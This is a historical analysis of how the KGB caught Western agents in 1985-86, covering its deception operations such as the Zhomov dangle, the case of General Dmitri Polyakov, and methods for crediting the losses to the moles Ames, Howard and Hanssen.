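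But the KGB's haste undermined the story. Some of the agents it arrested that autumn were people Howard had never heard of, and by the end of the year the SE Division had worked out that he could not be responsible for all the losses.

The KGB also lied to sources whom Ames had identified as working for the CIA. It gave them false reasons for earlier arrests, let them pass these on to the CIA, and then arrested them too. These sources were a better channel than a dangle because they believed what they were reporting, so no test of their honesty would have revealed the deception.

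The KGB also had one arrested agent contact somebody in the United States so that the FBI would think he was free and safe. The Americans had few ways to check. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI did not learn of the arrests of Motorin and Martynov until late 1986, about a year after they happened. Soviet officials who met CIA officers hinted that other agents had failed because of careless methods or personal weaknesses.

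The false story of a bugged embassy was more ambitious, because one technical penetration could explain many losses. Orleans, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, describes six anonymous letters that a CIA officer in Bonn received between March and October 1986. The writer, known as Mister X, said he was a KGB officer and claimed that the KGB had discovered a recently lost agent through a technical penetration of the CIA's Moscow station. The CIA later concluded that Mister X did not exist. Unless the Moscow station also held papers about Motorin and Martynov, his story would not easily have explained how the KGB caught them, because the Americans had recruited and met them in Washington.

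A real case then revived the bugged-embassy theory. In 1985 the KGB had used a woman to entrap Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the American embassy in Moscow. He confessed to a CIA officer in Vienna in late December 1986. The following February another guard, Arnold Bracey, told investigators that Lonetree had admitted letting the KGB into the embassy. If this was true, the KGB might have read the CIA's records there, which would explain the losses without a mole.

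A small CIA team that had been studying the losses since October 1986 spent several months on this possibility. Bracey withdrew his statement. Lonetree denied letting anyone in, and polygraph tests supported him. By the end of August 1987 most of the team regarded the case as a "dry hole". The KGB doesn't seem to have planned the confusion, but in September Ames wrote a message to the KGB from Rome speculating that Lonetree would divert attention from him.

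At a meeting in February 1988, CIA and FBI officers agreed that Lonetree had probably not let the KGB into the embassy. But the minutes show that they still thought a technical penetration of the embassy could explain most of the losses.

### GTPROLOGUE

The KGB's most elaborate deception used a real officer of the Second Chief Directorate, Aleksandr Zhomov. Orleans reconstructed the case from published sources, since the CIA's files remain secret. On 22 December 1986 Valentin Klimenko, head of the department that dealt with Americans in Moscow, reportedly met Zhomov away from KGB premises and gave him a month to plan "something special" for the CIA.

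Zhomov was 32 and spoke almost perfect English. He supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow, and would have been so valuable to the CIA if he had changed sides that nobody expected the KGB to risk him. In 1971 a CIA officer named Burton Gerber had reviewed past cases and found none in which the KGB had used one of its own staff officers as a dangle. Colleagues in the SE Division gradually turned this finding into a rule that the KGB never would, though Gerber doesn't seem to have suggested that. Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about the rule. Ames also coached the KGB on making its dangles more convincing.

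In May 1987, Zhomov passed a packet to Jack Downing, the CIA's Moscow chief, on the overnight Red Arrow train from Moscow to Leningrad. It contained recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, and a long unsigned note. In the note, Zhomov described his job, complained about the Soviet system and his failing marriage, and offered to spy in return for a new life in America. The CIA gave him the codename GTPROLOGUE.

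Zhomov also dictated how they would communicate. On Friday nights Downing was to park outside one of several restaurants or cinemas and leave his car unlocked with his briefcase inside. Zhomov would go through the briefcase, on the pretext of looking for diplomatic mail, and leave documents in it. If Downing had left a specially marked envelope, Zhomov would take it.

Downing went out every Friday, but Zhomov appeared only about once a month. Under this arrangement, Downing could never question him at length. If Downing asked for a proper meeting, Zhomov could reply that his own surveillance teams would notice his absence.

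In June Zhomov warned that the KGB was about to send the Moscow station a series of false volunteers. They arrived over the next few months, as he had described. This correctly suggested to the CIA that he had access to real secrets. Turning the volunteers away might have made the KGB suspect a leak, so the station accepted them and spent most of its time on cases it knew were worthless. It kept running the cases even after a KGB blunder plainly exposed two of the volunteers as false.

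That same month, by Orleans's account, Zhomov delivered the message for which the KGB had set up the operation. He gave the CIA a complete and accurate list of the agents whom the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, with the fate of each. He attributed every loss to brilliant surveillance by the Second Chief Directorate, helped by mistakes that the CIA and its agents had made. The CIA could confirm many of the facts, which made the false explanation more believable. CIA officers in Moscow were already worried that the KGB had developed a form of surveillance they could not detect or shake off.

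Gerber, who by then headed the SE Division, and his deputy Paul Redmond were suspicious from the beginning. They continued because a genuine Zhomov would be a great prize, while a false one would at least reveal what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe. This was sensible, but the CIA didn't fully work out what the second possibility implied. If Zhomov was false, the KGB was risking a valuable officer to persuade the CIA that surveillance had caught its agents, and the most obvious reason would be to protect a mole. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the same gap in the wider investigation. Even when officers recognised a KGB story as a trick, they do not appear to have moved any closer to concluding that it was hiding a human source.

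Zhomov's later reports contained little that could hurt the KGB. He answered test questions vaguely and said he was saving his best information until he reached America, yet he never asked when he could leave. Some CIA managers resisted asking him harder questions in case they angered him. In November 1989 a former Second Chief Directorate officer, Sergey Papushin, defected in New Jersey. He recognised Zhomov from a photograph and said he was happily married and doted on his daughter. By April 1990 the five people at headquarters who knew about the case were voting informally after each exchange on whether Zhomov was genuine. Only about half of these votes produced a majority who thought he was.

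The CIA then offered Zhomov the escape he said he wanted. A genuine agent would presumably accept, while a false one would have to find an excuse or really defect. Zhomov agreed, supplied passport photographs and received an altered American passport through a dead drop. He was to leave Russia for Estonia on 10 July and take a ferry to Helsinki.

Zhomov had not arrived by 14 July. That night the new Moscow chief, Mike Cline, and his wife took the Red Arrow train to Leningrad in case Zhomov tried to make contact. A man, possibly Zhomov, slipped her an angry note saying that the passport identity was too dangerous to use and that he would have to lie low. In Leningrad the Clines were under unusually heavy surveillance, and Zhomov was openly among the watchers. The SE Division concluded that the KGB had controlled him throughout. The KGB had acquired a CIA passport and the details of an escape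 route.

Ames, who did not know about the deception, spent part of 1990 warning the KGB about GTPROLOGUE. His handler apparently assured him that this agent would not expose him. Orleans suggests that the warnings helped the KGB check on Ames, because it could compare his reports with what it already knew from Zhomov.

### Conflicting dates and the effect on the mole hunt

The Senate committee describes what is almost certainly the same operation without naming Zhomov. It says that in June 1988 the KGB had one of its officers give the CIA information about five of the agents Ames had betrayed, blaming poor methods in each case. Orleans dates the approach to May 1987 and says Zhomov explained all the losses. He acknowledges that Sandra Grimes and Jeanne Vertefeuille, two CIA officers who helped find Ames, also date the start to June 1988. But he prefers the earlier date because most of the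 published evidence supports it, including a timeline by Milton Bearden, who took over the SE Division in 1989.

The false explanation seems more likely to have reached the investigators in June 1988. The committee connects the explanation with a briefing that Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, received on 1 July 1988. It also says that in the autumn of 1989 investigators were still analysing what a KGB officer had told them a year earlier. Zhomov could have made his first approach in 1987 and offered the explanation later, though Orleans doesn't describe it that way.

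The two accounts also differ about money. Orleans writes that Ames sold the names in June 1985 for $2 million. According to the committee, the Soviets first offered him the $2 million some time between October and December. The committee is probably more reliable on this point because its chairman interviewed Ames and its staff had the records of his debriefings.

It is difficult to say how long the deceptions delayed the search for the KGB's sources. Orleans found no evidence that Zhomov convinced the CIA that surveillance was a more likely cause of the arrests than a mole. According to the committee, officers disagreed about whether his information was genuine and spent time analysing it over the next two years. In 1989, his reporting apparently also led the CIA to dismiss a genuine Russian volunteer, Sergey Fedorenko, as a possible KGB plant.

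But the CIA also lost a good deal of time for reasons unrelated to Zhomov, so the KGB was not responsible for the whole delay between the first arrests and the discovery of Ames. In January 1990 the Treasury reported three large cash transactions by Ames. The investigator handling the inquiry left that month for a two-month training course, and nobody took over while he was away. When he came back, his superiors gave him other leads to follow.

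### Why the KGB's explanations prove little

The KGB was willing to risk one of its best-placed officers to make it look as if surveillance had led to arrests that were actually due to Ames. At least while a mole was still at work, the KGB had reason to credit surveillance whether surveillance or the mole had exposed an agent, so such a claim is almost no evidence of which one did.

The KGB kept its moles secret from most of its own staff, so an officer who had followed someone might sincerely but wrongly believe that the surveillance had exposed the spy. According to a CIA article on defectors, none of the KGB officers who came over after the Cold War knew about Ames. The CIA could therefore learn very little from such a defector saying he had never heard of a mole.

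The incentives changed once Ames was in prison, because veterans of the First Chief Directorate could claim credit for him. Cherkashin published a memoir in 2005. Klimenko, who served in a different directorate, described the Zhomov operation in some detail in his 2018 memoir. Officers from each directorate have a reason to play up their own part, so dates are often more useful than recollections. If the KGB began searching a man's flat or arranging his recall before any known mole could have named him, either it had found him by other means or somebody else had betrayed him.

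## The case of General Dmitri Polyakov

General Dmitri Polyakov of the GRU offered to spy for the Americans in New York in 1961, and the KGB arrested him in 1986. His case contains evidence both for and against the claim that the KGB caught Western spies through moles. Two moles gave him away, about five years apart. But Soviet military counterintelligence maintains that it suspected him long before his arrest, and that a superior stopped it from investigating further.

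Polyakov was clearly an important agent. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Sandy Grimes* (1998), Grimes, who later helped find Ames, recalls that she joined the CIA's GRU branch in 1967 and soon discovered that the branch was cover for the Polyakov case.

### From New York to New Delhi

According to *Death of The Perfect Spy* (Shannon, 1994), Polyakov was a bookkeeper's son from Ukraine who won decorations as an artillery officer in the Second World War and then joined the GRU. In the 1950s the GRU sent him to the Soviet mission to the United Nations in New York, where he directed spies who had no diplomatic cover. By 1961 he was on a second tour there. An FBI squad had recruited some of his acquaintances to report on him, and that summer one of them heard him make anti-Communist remarks. John Mabey, who supervised the squad, describes what happened next in *Interview with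 John Mabey* (National Security Archive, 1998).

Polyakov asked this acquaintance to put him in touch with the general who commanded the US First Army in New York. The FBI never found out why Polyakov chose him, but the general agreed to help and invited Polyakov to a cocktail party on Governors Island in early November. At the end of the evening, Polyakov took the general aside and asked to meet someone from the CIA. The FBI had the general hold a second party that month and sent Mabey. Polyakov told Mabey he had changed his mind and headed for the door. He held back again at Columbus Circle. He began naming people only at a later meeting, in a car near Grant's Tomb.

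For several months they met about once a week in safe houses. Polyakov had trained "illegals", spies who lived abroad under false identities, and he identified all those he knew of in the United States, including two couples he had taught. When he sailed for home, Mabey and a colleague travelled on the same ship with thousands of photographs for him to identify. Afterwards they sank the photographs in the Atlantic in a plastic sack weighted with torch batteries.

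Then Polyakov went silent for about two years. He had said that he could read The New York Times at work in Moscow, so the Americans signalled to him through its classified advertisements. One, addressed to "Moody-Donald F.", appeared for ten consecutive days in May 1964, Michael Wines reported in the Times in January 1990. Polyakov eventually sent back a short message. In late 1965 Polyakov, by then military attaché in Rangoon, went to the American embassy on the pretext of buying a used car and asked for "John". When Mabey arrived in January, Polyakov hugged him and asked where the hell he had been, Mabey told the National Security Archive. The CIA then took over the case.

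Polyakov later headed the GRU's China section in Moscow, served twice in New Delhi, and became a general in 1974. His documents and the transcripts of his briefings filled 25 file drawers at the CIA, according to Shannon. The documents included more than 100 issues of the secret version of *Military Thought*, the Soviet general staff's monthly journal, and a list several inches thick of the Western military technology that Soviet spies were trying to obtain. He also exposed a number of Westerners spying for Moscow.

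### How he protected himself

Polyakov took no more than $3,000 a year, mostly in the form of power tools, fishing gear and shotguns. His American handlers believed he limited his pay on principle. According to a 1999 Russian history of counterintelligence, partly translated in Espionage History Archive's *Washington's GRU General*, he knew that extra cash would attract attention. Both explanations could be right. Investigators therefore had none of the unexplained spending that the prosecution later used against Motorin.

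He also asked for cheap lighters and pens, which he gave to GRU colleagues who did him favours. The CIA helped his career by giving him minor secrets and two Americans he could present as his own recruits.

In Moscow, Polyakov used a handheld device the CIA had built for him. It encrypted the messages he typed and sent each one to a receiver in the American embassy in 2.6 seconds as he rode past on public transport. The Russian account says he also transmitted into the window of a CIA officer's flat on Leninsky Prospect as he walked by. Because he didn't have to meet anyone to send a message, the KGB could have followed every CIA officer in the city that day without seeing him.

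The same account says that he refused to use dead drops because he thought them too vulnerable, but the Americans remember him using them. According to Shannon, he stole hollow artificial stones from the GRU's stockroom and left them in meadows with film inside. Grimes says the CIA followed his advice on where to put the drops and when to empty them. Time reported that he had a clock in his flat that lit up when the CIA had cleared one. The Americans are more likely to be right, since they collected the packages. If the KGB really believed that he never used dead drops, it had missed a good part of his spying even after months of questioning him.

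### The two betrayals

Hanssen first sold secrets to the GRU between November 1979 and the spring of 1981. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the most significant concerned the identity of a long-time FBI source inside the GRU, whom it does not name. Other writers say he was Polyakov. Diplomatizzando's *How to catch a mole*, a review of a memoir by Grimes and her colleague Jeanne Vertefeuille, dates the betrayal to 1979 and says Polyakov was recalled afterward. Volodarsky and Gordievsky (2007), in *Untangling the web of deception*, give the same order of events and add that Polyakov's superiors forced him to retire.

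Polyakov was ordered back to Moscow in June 1980. His CIA case officer in New Delhi was worried and told him he would always be welcome in America. "Don't wait for me," Polyakov answered. He had turned down similar offers from Mabey years before. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Hanssen's tip caused the recall. Polyakov was almost 59, and Time's account of Ames's victims says only that he was approaching retirement age.

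Polyakov then lived in Moscow for more than five years without being arrested. Blakemore (2019), in *The Spy Who Kept the Cold War From Boiling Over*, writes that in 1984 the CIA noticed a recipe for coot, a small water bird, in a Russian magazine. Polyakov had agreed to publish one if he wanted to get in touch. If the story is true, he was still free at least three years after Hanssen gave him away. But the story comes from a popular article that gives no source for it, so it is weak evidence.

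Ames named Polyakov in 1985, the KGB arrested him in 1986, and the Soviet authorities executed him on 15 March 1988. The Americans had no confirmation of his fate until January 1990, when Pravda reported that the KGB had caught him sending messages to the CIA. Some of the American experts Wines interviewed rejected this account because they believed he had stopped spying by then. Pravda credited the capture to a KGB colonel, Aleksandr Dukhanin, whom critics were accusing of bungling a corruption inquiry. In any case, the KGB would not have disclosed a tip from Ames, who was still working for it.

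### Why the first tip did not lead to an arrest

The most likely explanation is that the GRU kept Hanssen's information to itself. A traitor who had reached the rank of general would have given the KGB a strong excuse to search the whole GRU. By recalling Polyakov and retiring him, the GRU could cut off his access to secrets without a scandal. The timing fits, since the recall came about seven months after Hanssen's first approach. The KGB was also unlikely to learn about the tip from Hanssen later. The Inspector General found that when he volunteered to the KGB in 1985, he did not mention that he had worked for the GRU. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, based on timing and the rivalry between the two services rather than testimony from anyone who made the decision.

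The tip may also have been too weak to act on. Hanssen told the GRU nothing about himself except that he worked for the FBI, so the accusation against a decorated general came from an anonymous American and could easily have been a trap. Ames could support his accusations with CIA documents and answer questions. This explanation is compatible with the first, since a GRU chief who half believed the tip might well have decided that retiring Polyakov was the safest course.

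Blakemore mentions a third possibility, that the Soviets confronted Polyakov and used him to mislead the Americans during his last years of service. The main evidence for this is the gap between the tip and the arrest, but the other two explanations account for that gap just as well. This explanation also makes his later execution hard to understand. And if he retired soon after his recall, he had little time to mislead anyone.

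### The refusal to vet a general

According to the Russian history, military counterintelligence officers told their leadership long before Polyakov's exposure that he needed vetting. A deeper check required the approval of one of the KGB's deputy chairmen, who replied, "An intelligence general cannot be a traitor." The book also says that officers were constantly on Polyakov's trail, and that at one point he destroyed all his espionage instructions because he expected to be arrested.

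This account doesn't name the deputy chairman, date the refusal or explain why the officers were suspicious. People who failed to catch a spy for 25 years also have good reason to say that somebody senior blocked them. Still, the story embarrasses the KGB's leadership, and a history written only to praise Soviet counterintelligence could have left it out. It seems fairly likely that somebody proposed a check and somebody senior refused it.

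It is much less certain whether the officers had become suspicious on their own. Hanssen was still free in 1999, so a Russian book could not have revealed that an FBI mole had prompted the request. The translated text doesn't mention Ames either, although he had been in prison for five years. It says only that counterintelligence "managed to track down" Polyakov. The translator's introduction, written later, credits the two moles.

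Even if the officers did have suspicions of their own, these might have been weak evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that one of 200 intelligence generals is a spy, and that military counterintelligence becomes vaguely suspicious of 80% of spies and 5% of loyal generals. On average, it would suspect about ten loyal generals, and it would have an 80% chance of suspecting the spy. Any one suspicion would then be right only about 7% of the time.

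| What counterintelligence has (figures invented) | Chance that the general is a spy |
|---|---|
| A vague suspicion | 7% |
| The same suspicion and one mole's tip | 62% |
| The same suspicion and two independent tips | 97% |

The second and third rows are based on the assumption that a mole is 20 times as likely to name a given general if he is a spy as if he is loyal. On these figures, the deputy chairman would have been right to refuse an arrest on suspicion alone, but he refused a check, which is a much smaller step. Discreetly investigating eleven generals would have taken some manpower and caused some resentment in the GRU, but this would have done less damage than losing 25 file drawers of secrets by leaving the one spy alone.

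Polyakov's rank protected him in another way. Officers could presumably investigate a captain without involving a deputy chairman, so a general was less likely to be investigated on the same evidence. If Polyakov did destroy his instructions because he sensed surveillance, the suspicion had made him harder to convict without bringing the KGB any closer to an arrest.

### Whether he was under Soviet control at first

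Some CIA officers never believed that Polyakov was genuine. James Angleton, the agency's counterintelligence chief in the 1960s, had accepted a KGB defector's warning that later Soviet volunteers would be false. Mabey told the National Security Archive that when he came back from Rangoon, Angleton questioned him for most of a morning and made clear that he didn't trust Polyakov. By Mabey's estimate, the FBI and the CIA exchanged thousands of pages on the question and never agreed.

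Tennent Bagley, a former chief of Soviet-bloc counterintelligence at the CIA (Hoffman and Ostermann 2014, *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*), later revived the argument. In his book *Spy Wars*, he maintained that the KGB's Second Chief Directorate had sent Polyakov to New York in 1959 to deceive the Americans. Volodarsky and Gordievsky reviewed the book and asked whether this was possible, but left the question open. Bagley later cited Sergey Kondrashev, a retired senior KGB officer, as saying that Polyakov had passed disinformation to the FBI in New York. In this version, Polyakov genuinely changed sides during a later posting.

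Other sceptics argued that Polyakov had misled the Americans in arms negotiations by making Soviet nuclear missiles seem less accurate than they were. In the early 1980s the CIA's director, William Casey, ordered a review. It concluded that the charge that Polyakov was a plant "could not be substantiated", a former official told Wines, and another official said that it had refuted the claims about missiles. An earlier review had also appeared to clear Polyakov. It also concluded that another Soviet source at the United Nations, known as Fedora, was a KGB double agent, so the reviewers were evidently willing to reject a source.

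The people who worked with Polyakov reply that his information was accurate and too damaging for Moscow to have given away. Several of the Americans he named in New York went to prison, and he later told the FBI that the GRU had to change its whole system for running illegals because so many had been exposed, according to Mabey's interview with the National Security Archive. Orleans's article for the CIA supports their argument, at least for the later years. He writes that by the 1980s, KGB officers who ran double agents were afraid to release even genuine information of modest value, in case a superior later punished them. Such officers seem unlikely to have approved the release of a hundred issues of *Military Thought*.

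Mabey and Grimes have a stake in Polyakov being genuine, since he was the great success of their careers. Bagley's reputation was at stake too, because he had spent decades arguing that another famous Soviet defector was a plant. His original theory fits badly with the later documents and the execution. His revised theory is harder to refute because he accepts that Polyakov was genuine after New York, but the evidence for it is one retired officer's recollection, given decades later. Polyakov was probably genuine from the start. Even if he changed sides only in Rangoon, he spied for the Americans for about 14 years before his recall.

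### How to count the case

Almost 25 years passed between Polyakov's first approach and his arrest. He probably had good access to secrets for about 19 of those years, until he retired. He spent several of the 19 in Moscow, where the KGB could watch him.

Surveillance could be credited with the first lead if military counterintelligence had specific grounds to suspect Polyakov before November 1979, but the Russian account gives no date or grounds for its suspicion. It also says that the request for a check led to nothing, and the KGB doesn't seem to have moved against him until Ames had named him. His exposure is therefore attributed here to moles, though with less certainty than Motorin's and Martynov's. The case also shows that one mole's tip was not always enough. Hanssen sold his to a service that had good reasons to keep it quiet, and Polyakov stayed free until Ames went to the KGB.

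## How many of the losses of 1985 and 1986 moles explain

Polyakov was one of many agents the Western services lost within about two years. In January 1987 the head of counterintelligence for the SE Division's Soviet cases told CIA managers that he knew of no remaining Soviet case "producing anything worthwhile". Published totals range from about ten to more than a hundred, mostly because they count different things.

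### What the official figures count

Five of the figures below come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The number of executions comes from *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), a report on Ames by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least 10 | CIA and FBI sources executed after Ames gave the KGB information about them |
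| 16 | Recruited agents lost in 1985-86, by the CIA's count of July 1988 |
| Over 20 | Operations betrayed in the same period |
| As many as 30 | CIA and FBI operations against the Soviets that had failed or run into trouble |
| 45, plus two technical operations | Soviet and East European cases that had failed or showed problems, in a memo of November 1986 |
| Over 100 | Soviet and East European cases that Ames admits passing on in nine years |

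An "operation" or "case" could be someone who gave the CIA useful information without being fully recruited. The November 1986 memo also covered Eastern Europe and included cases that only looked troubled, and some of the agents in those cases may have been safe. The early totals were also incomplete, since in late 1987 the CIA learned that the Soviets had arrested three more sources, all recruited before 1985.

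Sources also differ on how many of the agents died. Time reported that the CIA lost three dozen agents and that ten of them, or 28%, were executed. The Defense Human Resources Activity, a Pentagon agency, says that Ames identified ten clandestine agents, at least nine of whom were executed, and separately that he identified many agents run against the Russians. The ten may be the top-level cases in the June 1985 delivery. Anyone who took them for all the agents Ames exposed would greatly overestimate an exposed agent's chance of being executed.

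The count of 16 is the most useful for testing the claim about moles because it covers only recruited agents and because the CIA also recorded which of them Howard could have betrayed. It is still imperfect, since the CIA did not publish the agents' names or say how highly it had ranked each one.

### What Howard could not explain

According to minutes of a meeting between the CIA and the FBI on 20 July 1988, Howard certainly knew about three of the 16 agents, might have known details about seven others, and couldn't have known anything about the remaining six. He could therefore account for at most ten of the 16 losses, or about 62%. The real number could be much lower, since he may not have betrayed every agent he knew about.

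The other six needed another explanation. The senior CIA official who reviewed the lost cases in 1986 had suggested that each agent could have been caught through his own mistake or his case officer's. But the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that by 1988 the FBI had heard several facts that made this unlikely. The losses were far higher than in any earlier two-year period. Tests had found no penetration of the CIA's communications, and no evidence had emerged that Lonetree let the KGB into the Moscow embassy. Some of the lost cases had begun after Howard left the CIA in 1983.

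By then the FBI's counterintelligence experts were convinced that a human source was responsible. They reasoned that the KGB would not have arrested and executed people so quickly without reliable, detailed information, and that the source probably had access to the full range of Soviet operations. But the two agencies did not begin a joint investigation until 1991.

A second source of that kind could explain the other ten losses as well as the six. The 1988 figures therefore imply that Howard accounts for at most ten and somebody else for at least six, but they don't show how to divide the ten between them. In 1986 *The Spy Who Got Away* attributed Tolkachev's arrest to Howard alone, which was reasonable at the time because nobody outside the KGB knew about Ames.

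Looking at the cases together also narrowed the list of suspects. As many as 250 people in the FBI's Washington office alone probably knew about Motorin and Martynov. But only about forty CIA employees had access to all the agents lost in 1985 and 1986, and Ames was one of them.

### Seven agents whose cases can be dated

The table lists seven of the best-known agents. The fifth column gives the known moles who named each man, or are presumed to have, even if they did so too late to explain his recall or arrest.

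| Agent | His own service; whom he spied for | Time as a spy | Recall or arrest | Moles who named him | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oleg Gordievsky | KGB; MI6 | 11 years | Recalled 17 May 1985 | Ames, by his own account in June | Escaped |
| Sergei Bokhan | GRU; CIA | 10 years | Told to go home 21 May 1985 | Ames, by his own account in June | Escaped |
| Leonid Poleshchuk | KGB; CIA | Unclear; recruited in Nepal | Lured home from May; arrested by 3 August 1985 | Ames, by his own account in June | Executed July 1986 |
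| Adolf Tolkachev | None (engineer); CIA | Over 7 years | Arrested June 1985 | Howard, then Ames | Executed September 1986 |
| Valeriy Martynov | KGB; FBI and CIA | About 3½ years | Arrested November 1985 | Ames, then Hanssen | Executed by May 1987 |
| Sergey Motorin | KGB; FBI | Up to 5 years | Arrested November or December 1985 | Ames, then Hanssen | Executed by February 1987 |
| Dmitri Polyakov | GRU; FBI, then CIA | About 19 years | Arrested 1986 | Hanssen (to the GRU), then Ames | Executed March 1988 |

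A known mole had probably named four of the seven agents (Tolkachev, Martynov, Motorin and Polyakov) before the KGB moved against them. The other three were in trouble before any known mole admits to having named them.

These seven are not a random sample. They are well known partly because journalists and investigators wrote about the moles who betrayed them, or because the agents or their families could tell the story. The Senate committee also describes two unnamed CIA agents posted in European countries. One is the agent who never came back from his leave in August 1985, and the other was seized by Soviet officers that November. Both were executed, and Howard had not known about either. Including Boris Yuzhin, the third KGB officer in Hanssen's letter, would add another agent whom two moles named.

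It is also unclear exactly when Ames named some of the others. In his interview with the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1994), he said that he kept giving the KGB new names throughout the summer of 1985. He lost access to files when he began language training that autumn, so he "ransacked" his memory for older cases and described them in letters. The list of agents Ames betrayed might therefore include someone who was arrested in August 1985 but whom he did not name until October.

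### Counting an agent whom two moles named

According to Time, the CIA later concluded that Howard was the first to betray Tolkachev and that Ames contributed to his downfall. Either man's information would probably have been enough for the KGB to catch him. Anyone who considers one mole at a time will therefore mistakenly conclude that neither made a difference, because the KGB could still have caught Tolkachev through the other.

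Different ways of dealing with this produce very different totals. The next table applies four of them to Tolkachev, Martynov, Motorin and Polyakov. Polyakov counts as a loss caused by Ames alone, because Hanssen's tip about him went to the GRU and did not lead to an arrest.

| Counting rule | Howard | Ames | Hanssen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the first mole to tell the KGB | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
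| Split the credit equally | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Give every mole full credit | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Credit a mole only if the agent would have been safe without him | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Crediting each mole with every man he betrayed gives seven betrayals of four men. Adding the number of agents Ames betrayed to the number Hanssen betrayed overstates how many people were betrayed in the same way, because some agents are on both lists.

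The last rule is useful for a different purpose, estimating how many agents a service would have saved by stopping one particular mole. If the FBI had arrested Ames in April 1985, it might have saved only Polyakov of these four, since Howard and Hanssen would still have named the others. This estimate may be slightly too low, because the KGB might have hesitated to act on Hanssen's anonymous letter if Ames had not already given the KGB the same names.

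The claim about moles and surveillance doesn't depend on which mole betrayed each agent. The right test is whether the KGB would still have had a reason to investigate the agent if all three moles had stayed loyal. On the available evidence, it probably would not have had one for any of these four, so all four count as losses to moles.

The choice of rule matters just as much for the 16 agents in the CIA's count. Suppose that Howard betrayed all ten agents he might have known about, and that Ames later betrayed all 16. Crediting the first mole gives Howard ten and Ames six. Splitting the credit gives Howard five and Ames 11. If a mole gets credit only for agents who would otherwise have been safe, Ames gets six and Howard gets none. But moles as a group would account for all 16 under all three rules, provided the KGB hadn't already suspected any of the agents.

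### The recalls of May 1985

Ames says he betrayed no genuine agents to the KGB until 13 June 1985, but Gordievsky and Bokhan were summoned home in May. CIA officials noticed the sudden recall of one of their sources that month, which supports the dates. The date for Poleshchuk is less certain. His son Andrei remembered, thirty years later, that the news about the flat had come "sometime that May". If it came in late June, Ames's betrayal could explain Poleshchuk's loss.

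*The Phantom Menace* (Wise, 2015), the print version of the Smithsonian Magazine article about the three men, describes how the FBI followed this up. Leslie Wiser, who ran the FBI's Ames investigation, flew to London in July 1994 to interview Gordievsky. Gordievsky was convinced that Ames had betrayed him, but confirmed the date of his recall. The FBI then began to look for another source, and in 2015 it declined to say whether it was still looking.

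Perhaps Ames gave the KGB genuine names earlier than he admitted. He drank heavily before his meetings with the KGB, and Wiser accepts that he may have lied or been mistaken. In the jail interview, Ames dated the big delivery to 17 June and said he could not reconstruct his thinking in the weeks before it. He also told the committee's chairman that he had made clear to the KGB in April that the deal was one-time. But he told FBI investigators that, in retrospect, he had left the first message open-ended so that the KGB would expect more.

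Ames might have misremembered a date by four days, but he is less likely to have forgotten that he betrayed genuine agents before receiving any money. The KGB paid him his first $50,000 on 17 May, the day Gordievsky received his summons. Ames had visited the Soviet embassy on 15 May and could have dropped a hint then. He would have had some reason to hide this, because he looks less calculating in his own story, in which he played a harmless trick in April and then did something like sleepwalking in June. But he had already confessed to much worse, and his plea agreement required full cooperation. He later wrote to Wise from prison that he was "quite sure" he had given no other names before 13 June.

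The KGB's treatment of Gordievsky also suggests that its first information was weak, since it drugged him to get a confession and then left him free. If Ames had already handed over documents identifying Gordievsky, the KGB would probably have had less need for a confession. Its actions would be consistent with a vague hint from Ames or from anyone else.

Howard is another candidate. The CIA believes he met the KGB in January and May 1985, so the timing fits. But he had trained for a posting in Moscow, while these three men were serving in London, Athens and Lagos. He might have heard of Bokhan, who had worked for the CIA since about 1975, but a CIA trainee was less likely to have heard of Gordievsky, an MI6 agent. Hanssen is a poor candidate because he seems to have been out of touch with Soviet intelligence from 1981 until October 1985.

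The KGB may also have found the men without a mole, through a handler's mistake or an intercepted message. "Joe", Poleshchuk's first case officer, blamed himself for the arrest for years, fearing he had made a mistake. Such a mistake is a plausible explanation for the loss of any one of the men, but a less plausible one for the loss of three in the same month.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Western services had 30 such agents, and that each had a one-in-ten chance per year of coming under suspicion through bad luck, independently of the others. The KGB would suspect one of them every four months on average. The chance that it would suspect three or more in a given month would be about 0.2%, and the chance of at least one such month in two years would be about 5%, which is unlikely but not absurd. A single intercepted channel or a new KGB method could also have exposed several agents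 at once without a mole.

Several people who know the subject well think there was another mole. Milton Bearden, the former head of the SE Division, told Wise that he was convinced of it and that old friends in MI6 were sure there had been one, either British or American. John Lewis, a former head of the FBI's national security division, said he had "always thought" so because of anomalies nobody could explain. Cherkashin has written that the existence of a fourth mole (after Howard, Ames and Hanssen) is "undeniable", but he handled Ames and may simply enjoy taunting the FBI.

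Bearden and Lewis are better witnesses, but what they told Wise seems to rest on the same unexplained losses, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. The theory of a single undiscovered traitor is also weaker if the three cases had different causes. Howard could have betrayed Bokhan, somebody in Britain could have leaked Gordievsky's name, and Andrei could have misdated the letter about the flat. This explanation is less tidy, but it requires one unexplained leak instead of three.

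The interviews and letters that Wise gathered have made the dates firmer and ruled out some easy explanations, but they have not identified anyone. The three cases should therefore count neither for moles nor for surveillance. Moles explain the other four of the seven cases in the table. That total would rise to seven if another mole betrayed all three men, and stay at four if surveillance found them all.

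### Agents the KGB was already investigating

The CIA and FBI minutes of July 1988 also contain evidence that surveillance played a part. The meeting ended with the observation that something "of either a human or technical nature" had made the KGB act against the newer sources and against others it had been investigating for a long time. The discovery of the agents already under investigation would normally be credited to surveillance, even if Ames later confirmed the KGB's suspicions.

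The minutes do not give the number of these agents or the evidence for the long investigations. Only a month earlier, by the Senate committee's dating, the KGB had planted its story that poor methods had exposed five of the agents. The remark in the minutes could reflect this deception, though it may have come from better sources.

A long investigation could itself have begun with a mole's information. If the GRU passed on to the KGB any of what Hanssen told it about Polyakov, the KGB might have been investigating Polyakov for years before Ames named him, on a lead that came from Hanssen. The agents also apparently stayed free until somebody supplied better information, even where surveillance had already made the KGB suspicious.

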